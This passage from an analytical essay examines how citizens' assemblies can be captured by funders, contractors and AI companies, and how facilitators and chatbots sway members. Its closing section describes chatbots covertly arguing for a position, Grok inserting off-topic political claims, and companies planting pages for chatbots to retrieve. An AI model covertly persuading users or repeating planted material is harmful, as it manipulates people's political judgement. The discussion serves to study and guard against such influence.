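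That word favoured a yes, but "if any" left members free to refuse. In November 2016 two thirds of the jury concluded that the state should not take the waste under any circumstances. Their reasons included the lack of consent from Aboriginal people, doubts about the economic forecasts and distrust of the government's ability to manage the project.

Opponents of the waste store had suspected that the government wanted to use the juries to manufacture consent. After the vote, supporters complained that opponents had been keener to take part. Neither side proved its case, but the vote against the store counts against the first suspicion. It shows that an assembly can reject what its commissioner wants even when the question and an official inquiry both favour it.

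The verdict doesn't show that the jury was free from influence. Volunteers can skew an assembly without the commissioner's help, and interested parties had suggested most of the witnesses on the second jury's list. The verdict also didn't bind Weatherill. He first proposed a referendum, then gave up the plan in 2017 after the opposition party came out against it.

A jury's rejection is at least visible, but if this jury had approved the waste store, outsiders could not have told from the vote whether the evidence had persuaded members or the government had captured them.

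### Do lotteries resist capture?

In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero bases his case for sortition mainly on the risk of capture. He argues that voters know too little to hold politicians to account, while industries have clear goals and can pay for campaigns. He would give lawmaking to assemblies of 300 people picked by lot, with each assembly responsible for one policy area. Nobody could then help a friendly candidate win a seat or gain influence over members by funding their campaigns.

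In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2021), the political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick doubt that random selection makes members harder to win over. A politician who wants to be re-elected has some reason to worry about what the public will think of a favour to a company, even if elections work badly. An assembly member who will never face the voters lacks that reason and might be easier to win over.

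An invented example shows why both arguments have some force. Suppose a company offers a bribe for a favour, and the deal has a one in five chance of being discovered. A politician who is caught pays a fine of £100,000 and loses a career worth £400,000, so the expected cost of accepting is £100,000. An assembly member would face only the fine, an expected cost of £20,000, and might therefore accept a bribe a fifth as large. But the company can also give the politician money legally, as a campaign donation, and sortition removes that option because assembly members don't run for office.

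The illegal route also becomes riskier as more people are involved, so small assemblies, though cheaper to run, are easier to lobby in secret. With a 75-vote threshold, a company may need as many as 26 of the 100 members to block a recommendation. If each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that all 26 keep quiet is about 6 per cent. In an assembly of 29 that requires 80 per cent support, six votes are enough to block a recommendation, and the chance that all six keep quiet is 53 per cent.

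Much lobbying would be too mild for anyone to report. A member of the road-charging assembly might get a call from an old colleague who now works for the camera company, or hear that the company is looking for "community advisers" next year. A rule that members must disclose contacts with outsiders helps only if they recognise such a call as a contact. The rule would be easier to follow if the organiser asked every member each weekend who had talked to them about road charges since the last meeting.

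*Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), by the political theorist Samuel Bagg, argues that lawmaking is so open-ended that whoever sets an assembly's agenda and guides its discussion has a great deal of discretion. Bagg would give randomly selected citizens the narrower job of overseeing decisions in which officials have a personal or institutional interest. For example, a panel might check whether a ministry awarded a contract for toll cameras fairly. It would need less help with that than with designing a system of road charges, so its staff would have fewer chances to steer it.

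Bagg's argument fits the cases better than the other two. In Britain and France, the disputes were about presentations, experts and organisers, and hardly anyone accused members of selling their votes. Guerrero, Landa and Pevnick are also mainly concerned with assemblies that make binding decisions. Most real assemblies only advise, which gives people less reason to bribe members and makes the commissioner's power to ignore their advice more important. But a narrow task protects members only if someone other than the body under scrutiny defines it. A ministry could easily word a narrow question so that the assembly never examines the camera contract.

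### The market for running assemblies

In *Can the market help the forum?* (2008), Carolyn Hendriks and Lyn Carson examined the business of running deliberative events. They argued that paying clients have helped to spread deliberative methods and given practitioners reason to improve them, but that commercial competition can also discourage practitioners from sharing what they learn and tempt them to please the client.

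Even an honest firm can be strongly tempted to avoid embarrassing the government that hired it. Suppose an organiser makes a profit of £40,000 on the road-charging assembly and expects to bid for ten more contracts of the same size from the same government. If an embarrassing report would cut its chance of winning each contract from 50 to 30 per cent, the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × £40,000, or £80,000, which is twice its profit from this assembly. The firm may therefore find reasons to rule a question about buses out of scope without being told to by the ministry.

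Contractors also have a financial reason to be fair, because one known for rigging assemblies would lose clients who need the public to believe the result. But this deters rigging only if other people can discover it. Having an independent body choose the contractor and pay in advance would help, because the next contract would then not depend on whether the minister liked the last report.

### Forums paid for by AI companies

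A company that commissions a forum about its own products can hold most of the points of control at once. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has commissioned several such forums. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by Landemore, describes three. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in Meta's virtual reality platform. In two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, more than 1,000 people each time, from several countries, discussed generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep users' data.

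Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants Meta to run these forums on a far larger scale and doesn't accuse it of slanting them. Meta held the first with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Academic partners offer some protection, because a scandal over biased briefings would hurt their careers, but they have less power over the choice of subject. The subjects Landemore lists concern how Meta's products should behave, which gives members little chance to ask whether Meta should build those products or who should regulate them.

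Deliberative polls also give the commissioner more freedom to interpret the results. Meta receives percentages instead of recommendations, and can decide what they mean for its products. If 60 per cent of participants want chatbots to remember less about them, the company can claim to have met that demand by adding a setting that few users will find.

OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of asking the public how AI should behave. The teams designed their own methods, so no single contractor shaped all the results. But OpenAI chose the teams and had no obligation to use what they produced. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

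Anthropic's case shows that a company can run a successful trial of public input without committing itself to repeat it. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to collect principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. The model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new set of principles for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new set with input from a few outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public.

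Her own plan would give these companies more responsibility, at least at first. She wants them to use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and shouldn't do, because no government can reach as many people as quickly. Online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would later correct the results. She wants the United Nations to make sure that the companies don't end up owning the process, and she concedes that if a single company's model were used, nobody outside that company would have an independent record to check. The company would also supply the software that turns people's answers into a draft. Her case therefore depends on the later stages, because without them the public would be left with a document about AI companies that those companies had produced.

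### Snohomish County

A local assembly in the United States came closer to separating these powers. In May and June 2026, some residents of Snohomish County, a county of more than 870,000 people north of Seattle, spent three weekends working out how the county government should use AI. The organiser was Civic Genius, part of the National Civic League, a non-profit that promotes public participation.

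Five foundations supported the assembly, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, and members received $500 each for about 40 hours. Neither the county nor an AI company covered most of the cost. The organiser, Civic Genius, went looking for a commissioner. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reports that Civic Genius wanted opportunities to promote civic assemblies, and that a university centre suggested two county councillors, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead. The council backed the idea by three votes to one. An organiser with its own funding has less reason to please the county, but it has a reason to want the assembly to look like a success, because it hopes other places will copy it.

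Barrett and Greene report that 32 of the 40 residents selected came on the first day and 29 finished. Reports that say 40 took part, such as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, are using the number selected.

The organiser's announcement, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, framed the question as how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient", which assumes that the county should use it. Some members disagreed, but they soon found out that the county was already using AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), members saw a list that included Microsoft's Copilot, number-plate cameras, and a tool that suggests what emergency operators should ask callers. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using all this. Another, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to stop it altogether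 but came to understand that this was "completely not an option".

She may have learned that AI can be useful, since she also mentioned translation services, or she may have inferred from the question what was possible. Members did push back against the question. The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

The sharpest complaint came from Jessica Rhodes, a member who works in a primary school. She accused the facilitators of being "very dismissive" when people raised the environmental effects of data centres. In Sanford (2026), *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, the head of Civic Genius, Jillian Youngblood, defends keeping members to the question the council needed answered. Both accounts could be true. But in National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organiser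 had promised experts on "ethical and environmental considerations". Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix. That was a reasonable compromise, and other organisers could offer it from the start so that readers can see which topics members wanted to discuss but the question left out.

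The witnesses included professors of law and technology, a former prime minister of Norway, a city councillor who also works for the computer company Dell, and Al Hleileh, the head of Civic Marketplace, a government procurement company with a stake in how counties buy software. An interested party can do much more harm by choosing the witnesses than by testifying. The county executive kept the county's own staff from speaking, to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Members were right to object, because questioning the officials who run these systems would have threatened the assembly's independence less than having to write rules without hearing from them.

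Members voted anonymously on their phones, so Mead, who was watching and would later vote on their proposals as a councillor, couldn't see who had supported what. Each recommendation needed 80 per cent, and 35 passed. One that failed, with 79 per cent, would have stopped the county from using AI to replace whole departments or types of job. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes, one short of the 24 required. No one has suggested that anybody lobbied against it, and Rhodes put the result down to a real disagreement about cost. But the county, as an employer, had an interest in the result.

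Outsiders could check a good deal because Civic Genius promised to open the meetings and publish the material, but the people best placed to check were less independent. FIDE North America, which specialises in such assemblies, advised on the design and was also responsible for evaluating the process, so it would have to criticise its own advice if the design was poor. KNKX's reporter, whose earlier stories on cities' use of ChatGPT had helped to prompt the assembly, both covered the members' work and answered their questions. Barrett and Greene wrote their account in partnership with Civic Marketplace and quote Hleileh at length on how good the members' questions were. They disclose the partnership, and KNKX discloses its reporter's role. There is no sign that any of this changed the recommendations. A county that wanted a stricter check could hire an evaluator who had no part in the design.

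The council has kept the power to decide. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that it formally recognised the assembly's work in July. Before the assembly met, the Herald reported that the council would explain which proposals it would adopt and why. Mead expects it to adopt only some, and told Sanford that it would be a disappointment if the council simply filed the proposals away.

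### An assembly independent of companies and governments

A county can ask residents about its own software, but no county or country can settle how fast the most powerful AI systems should develop. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such calls won't stop the race, because each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

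Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compare this to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, but anyone who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. The hunters need assurance more than punishment. For AI, according to Landemore and Tang, that assurance requires a way to verify that companies are keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all the parties believe.

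Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems much like an employee's. Landemore and Tang reply that if the companies engage the evaluators and define the risks, the evaluations can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

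The objection to Opinion Leader also applies to the evaluators, but independence would be harder to achieve for a global assembly than for a county one. If neither companies nor governments pay, foundations are the most likely source of money, and some of the largest funders of work on AI owe their wealth to technology companies. The United Nations, which Landemore favours as a guarantor, is an organisation of governments, and the United States and China together provide more than 40 per cent of its regular budget. Each contributor would have less power to pressure the assembly if the money came from a fund with many contributors, none of whom could withdraw it once the assembly had begun.

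Some of the people who might run such an assembly are already campaigning for one. Citizens' Track on AI, which wants to make assemblies central to international AI governance, lists among its supporters Missions Publiques, a firm that helped to run the French convention. Such experience is rare and valuable, but it also means that some of the most knowledgeable advocates could bid for the contract to run an assembly.

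Choosing witnesses would be even harder. Many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and most of the rest depend on those companies for access to the systems. Excluding all these experts would repeat Snohomish County's mistake on a larger scale. The assembly could call them and let their critics question them, but it would also need evidence that no company could withhold, because a company that can end an evaluator's access can decide what the assembly finds out without suggesting a witness.

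Members would also face different risks when they returned to their home countries. A Dutch member who voted to slow down AI development would probably face nothing worse than criticism, but a member from an authoritarian state might be questioned by the police. A secret ballot protects both of them better than a rule against lobbying, because a government that cannot see how its citizens voted cannot as easily reward or punish them.

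## Group discussion and human facilitators

Suppose nobody has captured the road-charging assembly, but 70 of its 100 members arrive with the false belief, picked up from search summaries, that charges closed a third of the shops in every city that tried them. No witness corrects it. The members then split at random into tables of seven to talk.

About 88 per cent of the tables will start with a majority who believe the falsehood. If every table ends up agreeing with its majority, discussion will make the error more common. But more than nine tables in ten will include at least one person who doesn't believe it. If that person could always persuade the others, the error would remain at only about 7 per cent of tables. The effect of discussion therefore depends on how groups treat a minority that is right.

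### A fact that only one member knows

Psychologists study how groups share information with an experiment called a hidden profile. They divide information among the members of a group so that the best option is clear from all the facts together, but each member's share points to a worse one. The group can find the best option only if members tell each other the facts that only they know.

Four assembly members might be choosing between charging drivers £4 for each trip into the city and charging them £8 a day. All four have read in the briefing that the per-trip charge is cheaper for people who drive in once a day. Only one, a home carer, knows that carers may drive in six times a day and would pay £24 instead of £8.

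Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. If k members know a fact, the chance that it comes up is

1 − 0.7^k

The fact in the briefing, which all four people know, has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for the fact only the carer knows. With eight people at the table, the first figure would rise to 94 per cent while the carer's would stay at 30, so the group can miss what she knows even if nobody silences her.

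*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the first well-known experiment of this kind. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every student read all the points about each candidate, 83 per cent of the groups chose A.

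In other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all his bad ones. In one version, each student also read all of B's good points and just one of his bad points. The four students in each group still had the complete list between them, and the researchers had warned them that others might know things they didn't. Only 18 per cent of the groups with divided information chose A. In the version that favoured B, support for B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it.

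"Best" here means only that A had the most qualities that other students had rated as desirable, and a group could reasonably have weighed those qualities differently. But most groups with full information chose A, so the division of the facts must explain most of the gap.

The candidate with the most support at the start usually won. Across the whole experiment, 47 groups began with a single favourite, and 43 of them chose that candidate. All seven groups that chose A despite having divided information included, by chance, at least two students who already preferred him. This suggests that one doubter at a table of seven is unlikely to change the outcome. However, Stasser and Titus studied matters of judgement, where no accepted method settles the answer. A member who can show the others official figures on shop closures has a better chance of persuading them than one who only disagrees.

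Later experiments mostly confirmed the result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, groups that brought out more of their unshared facts tended to make better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. The share of the conversation spent on those facts correlated less strongly with decision quality, at 0.25.

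### Hearing the fact may not be enough

Even if the carer speaks up, the others may give her fact too little weight. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had people study partial information about job candidates and then read the record of a discussion that revealed all the facts. Hardly anyone found the best candidate. People who have already formed a preference tend to judge new facts by whether they fit it. Other researchers estimated that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if their members exchanged everything they knew.

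Repetition adds to the problem, as it can when witnesses rely on the same source. Three people at the table can repeat what the briefing says about drivers who come in once, but nobody else can back up the carer's account.

It therefore helps if members exchange facts before opinions. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40 per cent of groups told to do this found the best option, compared with 7 per cent of groups that began with their preferences. The road-charging assembly could easily do the same by having each member say what they know about driving in the city before anyone says whether they favour the charges. Members may still arrive with an opinion, though, and most groups in the experiment missed the best option even when told to share facts first.

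Disagreement sometimes helps too. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that groups decided better when their members started with different preferences. Stasser and Titus had expected the same, but when they split their students between the two weaker candidates, the groups were no more likely to discover that A was the best. A lottery should produce plenty of disagreement at most tables, but it will produce the least on points where AI-mediated information has given nearly everyone the same belief.

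Organisers can also create disagreement by asking someone to argue against the emerging decision. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which matters if the same people have to work together for several more weekends. Nicholson and colleagues tried a gentler method, asking groups to imagine that their choice of whom to hire had turned out badly, explain why, and then reconsider. These groups shared information better and made better decisions.

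Most of these experiments used small groups with an artificial task and little time. Assembly members have weeks and get to know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when the important clues were divided among the members. A carer may therefore find it easier to get her point across on the third weekend than on the first.

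### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll. Participants read a briefing with arguments for and against 47 proposals, talked in groups of about 13 with a trained moderator, and questioned experts. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend.

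Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared these voters with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions over about the same period without a briefing or discussion. The control group's opinions hardly changed. In Dallas, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and Democratic support for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

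Republicans and Democrats had started far apart on 26 of the proposals, with many people in each party choosing 0 or 10. Their average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26, and on 20 the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. People also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale of 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose by 14, while the control group's ratings moved by less than one point.

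The control group also rules out a purely statistical explanation for the shift in Dallas. Anyone who answers 10 in the first survey can only stay there or move down in the second, so the people with the most extreme answers will look more moderate later even if nothing has happened to them. This would happen in both groups, but the people with the most extreme answers moved significantly more in Dallas than in the control group on all 26 proposals.

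The control group can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds, because its members missed all of it. Fishkin and colleagues credit the combination of information and discussion, and cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed little. But in the Australian jury described earlier, most of the change came before the discussion. The jurors had heard evidence in person, which may affect people more than reading a briefing at home.

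### Changing minds and improving judgement

The fall in Democratic support for the savings bonds could be a sign of better judgement. Democrats at the event worried about the national debt, and many had perhaps never considered the cost. But support would have fallen in the same way, relative to the control group, if the briefing had overstated the cost. A control group can show that the weekend changed people's opinions, but not that it improved them, which depends on whether their reasons were good.

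Opponents can also become less polarised without becoming better informed, as when Republicans and Democrats come to agree on a false figure.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that people's changes of opinion after deliberation were related to how well reasoned the arguments were, although the results varied with the definition of a good argument. This is better than finding that people follow whoever talks most, but a well-reasoned argument can still start from a false premise, such as a third of the shops closing.

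Lindell, a political scientist at Åbo Akademi in Finland, notes that people who know less about a subject tend to change their opinions more. They have the most to learn but are also the least able to spot mistakes in what other participants tell them.

Testing judgement requires a question with a known answer. An organiser could pick a city that already charges drivers, leave its results out of the briefing, and ask members before and after their discussions to estimate how many of its shops closed. Discussion would have corrected some of the error if the estimates moved closer to the true number, but not if they only moved closer to each other.

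### Conformity, extremes and status

Critics of deliberation expect three distortions in group discussion. Members' opinions may become more alike because people want to fit in, the group may drift towards an extreme because most of the arguments favour the side it already leans to, and higher-status members may pull the rest towards their own opinions. A research team that included Fishkin looked for these distortions in 21 deliberative polls, mostly in the United States and Britain. The data covered 5,736 people in 372 small groups discussing 139 issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

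The team put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. It then calculated how far each group moved in the direction the critics feared.

| Distortion | What counts as evidence of it | How often it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Members' opinions become less spread out | 59.5% of cases | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the extreme it was already nearer to | 45.4% | −0.022 |
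| Domination | The group's average moves towards the starting opinion of its men, or its better-educated or richer members | 44.7 to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

A negative number means the groups on average moved the opposite way. All of these shifts are tiny compared with the typical change in one person's opinion, about 0.2. The better-off and worse-off members moved towards each other, and the better-off moved slightly further.

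This is strong evidence that discussion doesn't have to produce these distortions. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, and discussion made their choices more moderate, contrary to the theory that people in like-minded groups drive each other to extremes.

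The researchers who studied the 21 polls also infer that participants were mostly weighing arguments on their merits, but the evidence for this is weaker. Averages close to zero can hide some tables where a confident graduate won everybody over and others where the opposite happened. These measures would also miss a shared bias. If a falsehood moved every member of a group from 0.3 to 0.4, the calculation would count this as moderation because the group had moved closer to the midpoint.

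Deliberative polls also put less pressure on people to agree than citizens' assemblies do. Poll participants give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, with no show of hands along the way, while assembly members must settle on joint recommendations. As the deadline approaches, a member with doubts may drop them so that the group can finish. The researchers expect more conformity in formats that aim for a joint decision. Voting by secret ballot, as the members in Snohomish County did, removes some of the pressure at the end but doesn't reduce it during drafting.

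### What a facilitator decides

Someone has to make sure that the home carer gets to speak. A facilitator at her table might invite her in after the van driver has talked for five minutes, and ask whether anyone else makes several trips a day. Researchers who compared three mini-publics in the German city of Magdeburg found that groups can deliberate without a facilitator, but that having one brings some benefits. They also found that no single style of facilitation suits every purpose.

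A facilitator can also do damage with these powers, even without an opinion on road charges. Suppose the facilitator calls on people in the order they raise their hands, and the carer is slow to raise hers. When she does speak, the facilitator writes "cost to workers" on the flip chart, then closes the topic because lunch is ready. The other tables will see only those three words, which could describe almost anyone, and will never learn about the six trips.

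Evidence from a national consultation suggests that the choice of facilitator can strongly affect a group's conclusions. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, describe the consultation, which was held on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, and assigned discussion leaders to groups at random. Differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in what the groups concluded, and opinions moved towards the leaders' own preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so some leaders may have picked them up from their groups, though this would require leaders who were very influential and very easy to influence.

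Another experiment compared active and passive moderators who kept their opinions to themselves, and participants' views did not reliably differ between the two. Together, the two results suggest that a facilitator's opinions are a greater danger than an active style.

### Moderators with a script

Spada and Vreeland tested this directly in 2007 by randomly assigning opinions to moderators. They used a politics course at Yale University, where 107 students were to decide some of their coursework by binding majority vote. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

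The students first discussed whether to write three short papers or one short and one long paper. They met in 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator, and talked for 15 minutes before voting by secret ballot. Some moderators read out neutral remarks. Others made three scripted statements in favour of one option, at the beginning, middle and end. The only other way they were allowed to persuade students was by nodding or shaking their heads as students spoke.

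With neutral moderators, 17 per cent of students voted for the long paper and 83 per cent for the short papers. Moderators who argued for the long paper raised its support by about 20 percentage points. Those who argued for the short papers raised their support by 14 points, but this result is less certain because most students already favoured them. The moderators' scripts were then assigned again, and the groups discussed their exams. Moderators who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the popular one by about 20 points.

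Moving 20 people in every 100 would be enough to decide many of an assembly's votes. But each statement combined an endorsement with an argument, so some students may have changed their minds because the argument was good. Undergraduates may also defer to a graduate student more than assembly members would defer to a facilitator. The analysis treated the 107 students as separate cases, although members of each group received the same script and then influenced each other. The size of the effect is probably less certain than the published figures suggest.

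Spada and Vreeland think their experiment understates the problem. Their moderators complained that the script left them paralysed, and real moderators have far more freedom. Spada had watched moderators of public budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt people, shout, and warn that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects. Assemblies usually have trained facilitators with no stake in the outcome, so neither the conduct in Brazil nor the open arguments at Yale are a good guide to how they behave. A facilitator who dislikes road charges would more likely show it by summarising the arguments against them a little more carefully, and no one has measured the effect of that.

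### Checking on facilitators

Organisers often ask members whether the facilitator was fair. In America in One Room, more than 90 per cent strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is reassuring about open persuasion, but the carer may not notice that her point changed when it was written on the flip chart, and members at the other tables will not know that it did.

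A rule about speaking turns leaves less to the facilitator's discretion. Spada and Vreeland told some groups, chosen at random, that everyone must have a chance to speak before anybody spoke twice. In the discussion of papers, this raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, whatever the moderator said, perhaps because the minority was heard. The rule made no difference in the discussion of exams, where almost no one held the minority view. It would guarantee the carer a turn, but someone would still need to write down what she said.

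Scripts can make facilitators more consistent, and an organiser can publish them for both sides to check. But the Yale experiment shows that a biased script can bias the discussion at every table, so both sides have to check the scripts before the first meeting.

Spada and Vreeland suggest several other remedies, none of which they tested. Organisers could warn members that facilitators may influence them, since research on persuasion finds that warnings help people resist. They could ask facilitators about their own opinions beforehand and pair those who disagree. They could also assign facilitators to tables at random, as in São Tomé, so that an interested party can't place a sympathetic facilitator where it matters most.

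Observers could compare what members say with what the facilitator writes down, but small groups usually meet in private so that people can speak freely, and a stranger taking notes might inhibit them. It may be enough for each table to read and correct its flip chart at the end of a session, before anybody else sees it. This takes five minutes and lets the carer add "six trips a day".

Rotation spreads a facilitator's influence over many members, which weakens its effect on each. It also makes bias easier to detect. Suppose members rate their support for road charges from 0 to 10 before and after each session, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average change at a table of seven will then have a standard deviation of 2/√7, or about 0.76. If one facilitator pushes her table by one point, the organiser can't reliably detect it from a single session, because about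 one in five tables with unbiased facilitators would differ from the average by at least that much by chance.

If she leads six sessions with different members each time, the standard deviation of her average falls to 0.76/√6, or about 0.31. A consistent one-point push would then be detectable, since chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 800 cases. In practice the organiser would need more than six sessions, because people at the same table influence each other, so their changes are not independent.

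Comparing tables can't reveal a bias that all the facilitators share. Facilitators often have the same employer and training. Spada and Vreeland suspect that many professionals prefer agreement to conflict and want everyone to have a pleasant time. They suggest this might be why deliberative polls rarely polarise people while laboratory groups without moderators often do. An organiser could look for such a bias by bringing in a few facilitators from another firm, or by running a few tables without a facilitator, and checking whether those tables reach different conclusions.

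## Chatbots that members consult at home or in the room

Organisers can check their facilitators, but they have little idea what members do at home between weekends. A member of the road-charging assembly who couldn't follow the transport economist on Saturday might ask a chatbot for an explanation on Sunday night, and keep asking it questions for the next three weeks. Nobody else sees the answers, and she may repeat them at her table as things she has read somewhere.

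Many members will probably consult chatbots during an assembly. People already commonly use them to search for information, and members have a lot to look up.

### Why members are easier to reach than ordinary users

The most reassuring evidence about AI persuasion applies least to assembly members. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely changed opinions, largely because the subject rarely came up. Other political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances to argue. Immigration featured in 0.3 per cent of conversations on the researchers' platform, and abortion in 0.04 per cent. An assembly member studying road charges, however, raises the subject herself, asks follow-up questions and reads the answers carefully, because she will have to vote.

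The closest match to her situation is the side test in which the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Suppose members' opinions on road charges follow a bell curve centred on an even split. The initial shift in that test, 0.168 standard deviations, would raise support from 50 members in 100 to about 57, and the 0.101 that remained three weeks later would leave it at 54. If only 40 of the 100 members used the chatbot, support would rise by about three members at first.

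Timing may matter too. Participants who had given the covert chatbot a chance to persuade them within a day of the final survey moved by 0.099, about three times the average. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect, since these people may have differed from the rest. If recent arguments do have more influence, consulting a slanted chatbot the night before a vote would be especially risky.

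All this is an inference from experiments on the general public. Assembly members also hear witnesses who may contradict the chatbot, and they have to defend their opinions to other people, so they could be harder to persuade than these figures suggest.

Organisers keep members' names private, but a member who types "I'm on the citizens' assembly about road charges" reveals her membership to the chatbot's developer. A developer with a stake in the assembly's outcome could search for such messages.

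### Instructions and unintended slants

A chatbot can mislead a member because someone instructed it to, or because of how it happens to select and word its answers. In the first case, the person responsible can be caught. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and users noticed because the claims were so out of place. A member who asked about road charges would be less likely to notice a slanted argument about them, because it would be on topic.

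Outsiders could still detect covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that it has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can repeatedly ask the chatbot the same questions and look for answers that become more political. An organiser could do this cheaply by asking the popular chatbots the same twenty questions about road charges every week. Relying on members to notice the persuasion would be unwise. In the single open conversation about basic income, participants rated the chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than one that chatted about autumn, but it still changed their minds.

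Velez and colleagues also mention the concern that people may plant material for chatbots to find. The toll-camera company could publish dozens of pages designed to turn up when a chatbot searches for evidence on road charges. The developer would have done nothing wrong, and the chatbot's instructions would look neutral.

An unintended slant is harder to catch than a deliberate one, because there is no plan to uncover. In *Questionable devices*, Waller, Moats and colleagues (2024) describe what may be an example. They brought ChatGPT into day-long workshops on carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air) with eight groups of about eight people in London, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Belfast. Each group agreed on a question for ChatGPT near the start of the day, spent several hours discussing three methods using materials prepared by experts, and read ChatGPT's answer at the end.

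ChatGPT's answers hardly mentioned the three methods. Most introduced new ones, in a more cheerful tone. One participant said the answer she received had changed how she felt about carbon removal "a lot", and found the earlier methods "wishy-washy" by comparison. Another noticed that ChatGPT used words like "promising" where the experts' materials used phrases like "poorly understood". The researchers had not asked ChatGPT to promote anything. The first participant may have liked the new methods themselves, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, and not just ChatGPT's description of them. But a page of upbeat text seems to have outweighed the experts' warnings, even though she had spent hours with them.

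Another group did better. When it asked how low-income families could help remove carbon, ChatGPT suggested ways to emit less, such as sharing cars. Participants spotted the confusion because they had spent the day learning the difference. The workshops used ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old, and a current model would be less likely to make that mistake. Its answer would still include some methods and leave out others, and its tone could still be more or less hopeful.

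These workshops also provide rare evidence of people using their own chatbots during deliberation. Participants sometimes looked things up on their phones, and one put her group's question to Snapchat's AI and read out the reply. Another participant thought the reply was much like ChatGPT's. The moderators sensibly asked people who used their phones to explain what they thought the information added.

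Almost nothing is known about how members use chatbots at home. The University of Wuppertal's *Working for more political participation* (2025) reports that researchers there found hardly any data on AI use in citizens' assemblies, which suggested to them that it was either rare or unrecorded. Private use between meetings seems more likely to be unrecorded than rare.

### What trial juries can teach

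Courts have tried to control what a small group of citizens reads for much longer than citizens' assemblies have. Judges tell jurors to decide on the evidence presented in court and not to do their own research. In rare cases, they isolate a jury in a hotel. Massachusetts also prohibits jurors from using phones during deliberations (Casey, 2026, *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*).

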